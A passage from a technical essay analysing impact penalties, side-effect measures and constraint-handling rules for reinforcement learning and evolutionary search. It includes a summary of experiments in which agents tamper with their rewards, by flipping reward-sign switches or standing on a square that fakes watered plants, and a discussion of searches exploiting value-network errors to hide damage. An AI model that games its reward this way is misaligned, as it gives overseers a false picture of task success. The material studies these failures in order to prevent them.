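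Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, but this may not mean that varied rewards are harmful. The comparison appears to have kept the autoencoder's output at one number, which would make the additional rewards rescaled copies of the first. Because each reward had its own value network, the copies would have added estimation errors but no information.

The penalty raised computing time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per run. Learning the values once and freezing them is therefore practical, at least for one reward, but Turner and colleagues used the values to penalize individual steps and did not train on an end-of-episode comparison.

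### Racing towards a future task

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* comes closest to an episode-level version of relative reachability. After $T$ steps, the agent is in state $s_T$ and the inaction run is in state $s'_T$. The algorithm draws a goal state at random and sends two imaginary agents there by the best route, one from each state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other. If they need $n$ and $n'$ steps, the value of goal $i$ is

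$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}\right],$$

which is 0 if either agent can never arrive. The real agent receives

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s_T, s'_T),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of drawing goal $i$. The weight $D$ is 1 if the episode ends in $s_T$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the inaction run is five steps from the goal. If the agent is three steps away, the slower of the two takes five steps to arrive, so the value is 0.951. If the agent is eight steps away, the value is 0.923. If it has broken a vase that the goal requires, the value is 0. The agent gains nothing by getting closer to the goal than inaction would have left it. It also gains nothing by saving the sushi from a customer, because a goal that the inaction run can't reach has a value of 0 whatever the agent does.

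In a deterministic world, $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. The relative reachability loss for the same goal is

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}\big) = \gamma^{n'} - \min\big(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\big).$$

The agent cannot affect $\gamma^{n'}$, so maximizing the future-task reward is the same as minimizing relative reachability with the whole-episode baseline. In the example, moving from five to eight steps away lowers the reward by 0.028 and raises the relative reachability loss by the same amount.

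The equivalence fails when travel times vary by chance. Suppose two agents start from the same state, and each independently takes either one step or nine to reach the goal, with equal probability. Relative reachability is then 0. But the slower of the two agents takes nine steps three times out of four, so the value averages 0.933, compared with 0.952 for a single agent.

The weights $D$ determine how much this score depends on the final state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the weights on the earlier states add up to $1-\gamma^T$, and the final state has a weight of $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final state has 82 per cent of the total weight in a 20-step episode but only 13 per cent in a 200-step one. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 leaves only the final state, as Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Be Considerate* (2021). It also makes distance irrelevant to reachability,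 so a designer who wants distance to count needs a separate discount factor for $V_i$.

The experiments used Q-learning agents with ten sampled goals per estimate. This Vase environment has no conveyor belt, and the vase stands on the shortest path. In the Soko-coin environments, the agent collects two coins among two boxes or three coins among three boxes, and the quickest routes leave boxes stuck against walls. The table shows the average number of interferences with the sushi per episode and, for the other environments, the average number of side effects per episode.

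| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
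| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding only the ability to return to the start failed wherever the task was irreversible, since the agent can't put a coin back. With exact values and the baseline, the future-task agents made no mistakes. The approximate version used one small network to encode the current state and another to encode the goal, and updated its values for ten goals after every step. About a quarter of the side effects remained with two boxes, and about a third with three. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes.

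To compute the baseline without a simulator, the agents predicted the result of a noop from their own experience and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried one. This worked about as well as an exact model. The imaginary race is harder to replace because its agents need to know the best route to every goal.

### Errors in the difference between two values

An impact score subtracts one large value from another, so small errors in either can hide the difference. Suppose two attainable values are both 250, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 2.5 points. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of 3.5, and its absolute value averages 2.8. This false penalty is larger than the 2.4 points that an agent loses by putting half of all states out of reach. Using more auxiliary rewards makes the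 false penalty vary less between candidates but doesn't lower its average, because absolute values can't cancel.

Comparing only once per episode reduces the false penalty caused by the network's errors. If the errors at 200 steps were all independent, comparing at every step would add up to a false penalty of about 560 points, instead of 2.8 for a single comparison. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a network usually makes similar errors for similar states. Most of the error therefore cancels in a per-step comparison, where the two states differ by a single action. Less of it may cancel at the end of an episode, when the robot may be far from where the inaction run left it.

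All candidates share any error in the estimated value of the inaction run. If the correct value is 10 and the estimate is 9, a careful candidate whose final value is 10 has an absolute penalty of 1, while one that has lowered the value to 9 has a penalty of 0, so the penalty favors the candidate whose damage equals the error.

A designer using black-box search could compare states without using auxiliary values, learn the values beforehand and freeze them, learn them from the population's episodes, or run test policies from the final states. The resource requirements below assume 100 candidates with the same starting state, 200-step episodes, and either thirty auxiliary rewards or ten test policies that run for 50 steps.

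| Method | Simulated steps before the search | Extra simulated steps per generation | Value estimates per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State distance | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Frozen values | 1.1 million, as in SafeLife | 200 | 3,030 |
| Values from the population | 0 | 200 | 3,030 |
| Test policies | 0 | 50,700 | 0 |

The figures leave out the computation needed to train value networks. The discussion of evolution strategies below is analysis, since all the experiments used reinforcement learning.

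### Comparing states without values

A state distance has no estimation error and stays the same throughout training, but it is biased. For example, a distance based on position gives the same score to a box that the robot can retrieve and one stuck in a corner.

The SafeLife experiments included an agent that lost points for every cell that differed from the starting board. When the task was to remove red cells, and on the still board with more green cells, this agent caused less damage than the agent with frozen values but earned less task reward. Turner and colleagues attribute the lower reward partly to crates, which an agent can move and put back with little loss of attainable utility, while the cell count penalizes every move. On boards with spawners, the agent usually earned no reward. An inaction baseline should partly prevent this failure.

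A designer can also compare a few features that stand in for abilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a variant of attainable utility preservation this way. The variant averages the absolute differences in features such as whether the off-switch works, scored as 1 or 0, and needs no learned Q-functions. This is precise and takes little compute, but the designer has to know which features matter, and impact penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary. Candidates can also change anything that isn't on the list without being penalized.

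Another possibility is to learn which changes are irreversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) notes that people can tell whether a series of images is in the right order, since a broken vase never becomes whole. It uses a learned direction of time to measure irreversible disruption. Some related methods learn which of two observations normally comes first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that these methods look only within a fixed window of time, so they can misjudge a change that takes longer to reverse.

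### Freezing the values before the search

Frozen values have the most experimental support. The SafeLife agents used them, as did the planning agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, whose auxiliary values had already been learned by another agent. Turner and colleagues also suggest reusing values from earlier jobs. A factory robot that has learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate machines could keep those three value functions. It would then be penalized for breaking, dirtying or blocking the things those values depend on.

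Since the fitness function doesn't change, scores from different generations remain comparable. This matters for a genetic algorithm that keeps its best candidate unaltered.

The disadvantage is that the errors don't change either. A value network trained on random movement may be inaccurate in the states that a skilled robot reaches. Suppose again that a careless robot loses 2.4 points of value, the typical error is 2.5 points, and the penalty counts only decreases. Even with a perfect estimate for the inaction run, about one careless final state in six has an error large enough to hide the loss completely. Rerunning the best candidates filters out lucky episodes, but it doesn't help if the robot ends in the same state each time, because the network makes the same error. Over 1,000 generations, the search scores 100,000 final states with the same network and favours states where the errors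 hide damage.

One safeguard is to train a second value network on different data and use it only to check the current controller. If the impact score keeps falling under the network used in the search but not under the second one, the search is probably exploiting errors in the first network.

### Learning values from the population

A generation of 100 candidates produces 20,000 recorded steps. The evolution strategy ignores these steps when it updates the controller, but a separate program can use them for temporal-difference learning. After 50 generations, that program has a million steps, as many as the SafeLife value network had, without additional simulation.

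Turner and colleagues did something similar with a single agent that learned its auxiliary values and its task at the same time. They prove that tabular Q-learning still converges while the penalty changes, provided the agent keeps exploring every state and action. An evolution strategy doesn't satisfy this condition. Its candidates are small variations on one controller, so they tend to visit the same states.

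The resulting bias depends on which states the candidates have explored. If a program treats every route as impossible until it has been observed, as Krakovna and colleagues' program did, an unexplored final state looks like a dead end, and the penalty discourages new behaviour whether or not it is harmful. If the inaction run ends in an unexplored state, that state's estimated value is too low, and the penalty misses real damage. Final states are especially likely to be unexplored because the records stop there. To correct this, the designer can let a few candidates in each generation continue with random actions after the comparison.

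A candidate's fitness also changes as the value estimates improve, so the designer should score all candidates in a generation with the same version of the estimates. An evolution strategy that subtracts the generation's mean fitness then removes any shift that affects all candidates equally. A genetic algorithm has to rescore surviving candidates when the estimates change, or a harmful candidate could stay in the population indefinitely because its old score included too small a penalty.

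### Running test policies from the final states

A designer can measure what is possible in a state by running a fixed set of test policies from it, such as fetching the vase, opening each door and driving to the charging dock. The designer runs them from the candidate's final state and from the final state of the inaction run, then puts the measured numbers of steps directly into the future-task formula as $n$ and $n'$.

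Test policies need no value learning, but their results give only a lower bound on what is attainable. If a robot leaves a chair on the route to the dock, a policy that can't drive around it fails, and the impact score exaggerates the harm. If a policy is too clumsy to fetch even an intact vase, breaking the vase doesn't change the score. Better policies reduce both errors. The designer could evolve a policy for each test goal before the main search and then freeze these policies. This would avoid step-by-step value learning but require several more searches.

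In a deterministic simulator, one run per test gives an exact result for that policy. If the simulator includes chance events, a harmless candidate can receive a false penalty, as in the example with gusts of wind. The designer then has to give both runs the same random events or average several runs for each side of the comparison, which takes more computation.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a related idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to build a box and leave, and both need the only key. The second agent follows a fixed script. The first learns from its own reward plus a weight times the second agent's actual reward, so the experiment needs no value function for the second agent.

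| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

With a very low weight, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning the key would lose it 1 point and save the second agent 90, so it returns the key at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first. This goes beyond avoiding harm, because the score has no baseline and also rewards help.

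Their method for agents that act one after another adds the other agents' values only at the end of the first agent's episode, and assumes these values are known. One version caps each value at its starting level, so the first agent gets no reward for raising it further. They warn that an agent may avoid ending its episode if the final values are negative. Scoring every candidate at the same fixed step removes that incentive.

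The tests can also represent people or machines other than the robot. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. A test policy for a person in a wheelchair would detect a blocked ramp even if the blockage makes no difference to a robot with legs.

If every generation is tested on the same ten goals, the search can learn to preserve the ability to reach those goals and ignore everything else. Drawing new goals for each generation, and using the same ones for all its candidates, makes this harder. If damage affects 1 per cent of goals, ten random goals will miss it in about 90 per cent of generations, but over 100 generations it will almost certainly affect some scores. Because fitness varies with the goals, surviving candidates have to be tested again in each generation.

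If 50,700 additional steps per generation are too many, the designer can score candidates with frozen values and test only the current controller, for example every 50 generations. Running ten policies for 50 steps each from the controller's final state and from the inaction run's final state takes 1,000 steps. These tests don't depend on the value network, so they can reveal damage that the network's errors have hidden.

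## Weighing impact against task performance in a population

Once every candidate has an impact score, the search needs a rule for combining that score with the task reward. The examples so far have multiplied the impact score by a weight $\beta$ and subtracted the result from the reward. A search that compares many candidates at once can also limit impact, treat low impact as a second objective, or keep an archive of the best candidate at each level of impact.

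### Five candidates under four rules

Suppose five robots each get one episode to carry a box across the same room.

| Robot | Task reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| A drives straight through everything | 10 | 8 |
| B takes a slightly longer route | 9 | 3 |
| C creeps around most obstacles | 5 | 2 |
| D loses its way and bumps into things | 4 | 4 |
| E stands still | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows of the next table keep the best two robots. The last two rows keep as many as the rule allows.

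| Rule | Survivors |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | A, B |
| Reward minus impact | B, C |
| Reward minus 5 × impact | E, C |
| Highest reward with impact of at most 2 | C, E |
| Drop any robot that another beats on both measures | A, B, C, E |
| Best reward in each impact range (under 2, 2 to under 4, 4 to under 6, 6 or more) | A, B, D, E |

No weight puts C first, because B scores higher than C at any $\beta$ below 4 and E scores higher than C at any $\beta$ above 2.5. An impact limit of 2 does put C first, so a limit can select compromises that no weight would select. But a limit is a hard cutoff, and this one rejects B, which earns almost twice as much reward as C for one more unit of impact. The designer also has to know what one unit of impact means to set a limit.

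If impact is treated as a second objective, the designer can wait until after the search to choose among the surviving trade-offs between impact and task performance. E always survives because its impact is zero, and no robot can have a lower one. The method works with two objectives but not with thirty. If each auxiliary value counted as its own objective, hardly any robot would be worse than another on all of them, so selection would almost stop.

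The archive keeps D, which has no competitor in its impact range, and drops C, which shares a range with B. Archives and two-objective selection suit genetic algorithms, which keep individual candidates. An evolution strategy needs a single number for each candidate, so a weight or a limit is easier to use. With any of these rules, recording reward and impact separately lets the designer change $\beta$ or the limit without rerunning the episodes.

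### Setting the strength of the penalty

Attainable utility preservation originally used a fixed $\lambda$, with no principled way to choose it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts $\lambda$ after every action instead:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so $\lambda$ holds steady when one action in twenty is harmful. If a large enough $\lambda$ reliably makes the agent safe, the long-run rate of harm is guaranteed not to exceed $\alpha$.

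A designer could adjust $\beta$ in the same way after each generation, using test episodes of the current controller, but the original method's guarantee would not carry over. In that method, a higher $\lambda$ changes the agent's next choice. A higher $\beta$ changes only the direction of the next update, and the controller may need many generations to become careful. Meanwhile $\beta$ keeps rising, and the search may end up with a robot that stands still. The designer also needs a test for harm that is separate from the impact score, because otherwise the procedure only enforces a limit on that score.

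### Searching under a limit

Early in a search there may be no candidate that meets the limit. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) addresses this in how it selects candidates. The method draws candidates from a probability distribution over controller parameters, picks a group of elites, and shifts the distribution towards them. If too few candidates meet the limit to fill the elite group, it picks those with the lowest values of the constrained quantity, whatever their reward. Otherwise, it picks the candidates with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

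With two elites and a limit of 1, only E meets the limit in the example, so the method takes the two robots with the lowest impact, E and C. It then weights each elite by its reward, which gives a robot that stands still little influence on the next generation. (Anyone implementing this should follow the paper's definitions. The pseudocode prints one inequality the wrong way round and would pick elites from the candidates over the limit.)

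The cost can be any function of the whole trajectory, so an end-of-episode impact score would fit unchanged. Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot with a goal region and a bad region, in four combinations of reward and cost. The strictest limit required the robot to reach the goal without entering the bad region in at least half of its 30-step episodes. Starting from policies that broke the limit, the method found ones that met it in all four cases. CPO, a policy-gradient method built for constraints, needed far more samples to find one or never did, especially when the cost depended on the whole trajectory.

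In the strictest case, they also trained an ordinary policy-gradient method on the reward minus 100 times the cost. Its policies either broke the limit or had a very low cost, and those within the limit earned less reward than the cross-entropy policy. This is weak evidence that limits work better than weights, because they tried only one weight and changed the optimiser as well as the rule.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards (2023)* extends the sorting to several limits, ranking candidates first by how many limits they break, then by the total amount they exceed them, and finally by reward. A designer with separate measures for damage and blocked exits, for example, could use this ranking directly.

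Evolution strategies have more recently adopted limits too. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to assign transport jobs to vehicles on a factory floor. The completion time and the average delay are available to the search only after the last job, and the delay has a limit. To rank the candidates, the program repeatedly compares neighbours in a list. If both meet the limit, the one with more reward moves up. Otherwise, the program compares them by reward with a fixed probability, and the rest of the time it moves up the one with the smaller violation. The random reward comparisons keep some promising candidates that are slightly over the limit.

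The resulting policies met the limit on all eight training problems and in 97 per cent of tests on eight new ones, compared with 60 and 63 per cent for a leading constrained reinforcement learning method. Hu and colleagues chose ranking because weighted sums are hard to tune, but their theoretical analysis approximates the ranking by a weighted sum in which the probability of an exception determines the weights. The designer still has to choose how much impact matters, but the probability doesn't depend on the units of reward and impact. Hu and colleagues also rank candidates only against others that faced the same problem. Impact scores should be compared in the same way, since a robot can do more damage in a room with ten vases than in a room with one.

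Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, build the limit into fitness as

$$h = J - \lambda C - \tfrac{\mu}{2} C^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $C$ the average violation (each safety limit has its own pair of penalty terms, and a further correction applies when $C$ is small). With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, a violation of 1 lowers fitness by 2 and a violation of 3 lowers it by 12. The program scores candidates on the situations that the current controller handles worst. When the search finishes, it tests the controller on randomly drawn situations, adds any failures to the training set and starts again. A controller that passes has, with 99 per cent confidence, at most a 1 per cent chance of failing in a situation drawn the same way. In the simplest version of such a test, this takes 459 situations in a row without a failure.

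The task was to control either a small quadrotor or a pole on a cart with very small networks, within limits on position, speed and angle. The evolution strategy produced a controller that passed in 17 of 20 combinations of task, network size and control frequency. Constrained reinforcement learning passed in 1 of 20, under an easier check. The evolution strategy used far more computation, up to 1,000 processor cores for one to more than ten hours, while reinforcement learning took about three hours on one core.

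### What ranks discard

Many evolution strategies never use fitness scores directly. Salimans and colleagues replaced each score with its rank in the generation, so that a single extreme result couldn't dominate the update. *EA4LLM* (2025) gives a common version, in which the worst of $N$ candidates has rank 0 and

$$w = \frac{2 \cdot \text{rank}}{N-1} - 1.$$

The weights run from −1 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), the main alternative is the z-score, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

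The extreme result may be the one that matters for an impact penalty. The next table compares two generations that have the same four good robots and differ only in whether the fifth scrapes a door or starts a fire.

| Robot | Fitness, scraped door | z-score | Fitness, fire | z-score | Rank weight in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.41 | 9 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.71 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
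| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.71 | 6 | 0.46 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.41 | −100 | −2.00 | −1 |

With ranks, the fire counts as much as the scrape. With z-scores it counts somewhat more, but the other four robots' scores become almost identical, so the search learns little from their differences. Z-scores also limit how much the fire can count, because the worst of $N$ candidates can't score below $-\sqrt{N-1}$. That limit is −2 here and about −5.4 for a population of 30, the size that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* calls typical for language models. With two candidates the z-scores are always 1 and −1, a case that *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) singles out. Once the robot that started the fire has the lowest score, increasing $\beta$ barely changes its weight.

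A more serious problem arises when the search ranks single episodes. Suppose a careful robot always scores 9. A reckless one scores 10 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −990 in the other, so its average is 0. In a single episode the reckless robot nearly always ranks higher. Averaging several episodes before ranking helps, but slowly:

| Episodes averaged before ranking | Chance that the reckless robot ranks first |
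|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Ranking 300 single episodes and then averaging the ranks would not help, since the reckless robot would win about 297 of the comparisons. Unranked scores would favour the careful robot on average, but the reckless robot's score in a single episode has a standard deviation of about 100, much larger than the average difference of 9.

Few designers have the compute to run 300 episodes per candidate. With fewer episodes, they can make the disaster more common in training by starting episodes in dangerous situations, much as Cao and colleagues add every failure they find to the training set. They can also score the worst episodes instead of the average. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* does something similar, using a gradient-based method to constrain extreme costs. Scoring the worst episodes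 still requires the disaster to happen in at least one of them, and it usually won't with 20 ordinary episodes per candidate.

### Whether diversity preserves safe policies

An archive protects a safe policy from competition with higher-reward policies that behave differently. Nilsen's experiments on reward tampering are the closest available test of this idea, though they did not use an impact score.

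In one of the two gridworlds, Rocks and Diamonds, an agent earns a point per step for a diamond in the goal area and loses a point for each rock there. Two switches reverse the signs of these rewards. The best honest policy scores 93, while one that flips the switch for rocks and pushes everything into the goal area can reach 300. In the other, Tomato Watering, an agent waters plants that keep drying out, and a good honest policy scores about 15. The agent can score 54 by standing on one square that makes every plant look watered. A safety score that the search never received counted only the honest results.

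Nilsen gave each algorithm ten runs of a million evaluations. NEAT selects for fitness and groups similar networks to protect new structures. Novelty search ignores fitness and selects for unusual behaviour. Novelty search with local competition selects for both, comparing fitness among candidates that behave alike. MAP-Elites divides behaviours into cells and keeps the fittest candidate in each.

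The last three need a description of behaviour, and Nilsen tried two kinds. The task-specific description recorded where the rocks and the diamond ended up, or how many plants the agent watered and how many squares it visited. The generic description recorded only the agent's actions.

| Algorithm | Rocks, task-specific | Rocks, generic | Tomatoes, task-specific | Tomatoes, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
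| Novelty search | kept safe policies, but lost them in some runs | failed | some honest policies | poor |
| Novelty search with local competition | kept the best safe policy in all ten runs | kept it in many runs | some honest policies | every policy tampered |
| MAP-Elites | kept the best safe policy in all ten runs | kept it in most runs | some honest policies | poor |

NEAT, which uses no description of behaviour, lost its safe policies in Rocks and Diamonds and never found good ones in Tomato Watering. Variety in network structure didn't help, because networks with different structures kept evolving the same tampering behaviour.

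The generic description failed on the tomato task because agents can reach the tampering square by many different sequences of actions, and it counts each sequence as different behaviour. Diversity preserved safe policies when the description separated them from unsafe ones. An impact score might separate them without knowledge of the task, by putting a robot that breaks a vase and a robot that avoids it in different cells, but nobody seems to have tried this.

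The designer also has to identify the safe policy once the population has preserved it. In the successful runs, most of the population still tampered, including the fittest policy. An archive sorted by impact would show which cell to choose from, as long as its entries are reliable. Suppose a type of robot breaks the vase in 90 per cent of its episodes. If ten such robots run once each, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one misses the vase and enters the archive as harmless. Its high task reward then keeps safer robots out of the cell. The designer therefore has to retest the archived policies, particularly those in low-impact cells.

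### Using the parent as the baseline

If each candidate is compared with its parent, the controller from which the search produced it, the baseline changes every generation. A designer might still consider this comparison when doing nothing is unsafe, as in a moving car, because the parent's run is easy to obtain and never crashes if the parent drives well.

Suppose inaction leaves an auxiliary value at 10, and the parent, which breaks a vase, ends at 7.

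| Child's final value | Change from inaction | Change from parent | Decrease from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, spares the vase | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 7, breaks it too | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, does a little more damage | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If the penalty counts absolute changes, the child that stops breaking the vase has the largest penalty of the three. If it counts only decreases, that child has no advantage over one that breaks the vase again.

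Limits measured from the parent work no better. If each controller may end at most 1 point below its parent, ten generations of permitted changes can take the value from 10 to 0. A limit of 1 point below inaction would keep the value at 9 or above, however long the search ran. The stepwise baseline also moves, but its step penalties add up within one episode's score, whereas a candidate's fitness doesn't include its ancestors' penalties.

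Measuring impact against the parent causes another problem in evolution strategies with mirrored candidates. Suppose the parent ends at 7, one candidate at 6 and its mirror image at 8. Both candidates have an absolute penalty of 1, so the penalties cancel in the update and impact has no effect on the search. Counting only decreases gives penalties of 1 and 0, but the difference between them is half what it would be with the inaction baseline, which gives 4 and 2.

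A fixed reference policy avoids the drift. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the baseline instead of inaction. If the designer freezes that policy before the search, small changes can't accumulate past the limit. Comparing each policy with its parent can still be useful as an additional limit on how fast behaviour changes.

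### Damage done by the candidates

An impact penalty lowers a robot's fitness only after it has broken a vase. The penalty influences which controller the search finally selects, but it doesn't prevent damage by the candidates tried along the way. This hardly matters in simulation, but it does in a real office. At one episode per candidate, a search with 100 candidates per generation runs 100,000 episodes over 1,000 generations. If a robot breaks a vase in 1 per cent of those episodes, the search breaks 1,000 vases.

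Lehman points out that even a perfectly specified fitness function doesn't remove this danger, because the search has to encounter a harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it. Starting from a safe controller isn't enough either, since a random mutation of it may be unsafe. Evolution strategies keep making such mutations until the end of training, even if the designer later deploys only the unperturbed controller.

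Limits on average cost have the same weakness. When Wen and Topcu started their search from policies that met the limit, the search soon left the permitted region, then returned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods with an adjustable penalty can break their constraints while the penalty is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training. However, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports no violations when training started from an acceptable policy on simulated robots that had to keep to a speed limit.

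An end-of-episode score is particularly unsuited to preventing damage during an episode, because it is available only after the robot has finished. A separate monitor has to block dangerous actions or stop the episode. Lehman doubts that exploration can be made safe without some human involvement, whether people build an accurate model for detecting catastrophes, label the possible causes of harm, or watch the robot and intervene.

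The usual precaution is to search in simulation and move only the selected controller to the real machine, as Cao and colleagues did. Their plain evolved controllers balanced the real pole and flew the real quadrotor through its waypoints. They also evolved controllers that add a learned correction to a conventional controller. These passed the simulated safety test in all 20 combinations, more often than the plain ones, but the best of them crashed the real quadrotor at both control frequencies. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to differences between the real quadrotor and the model on which the conventional controller was based.
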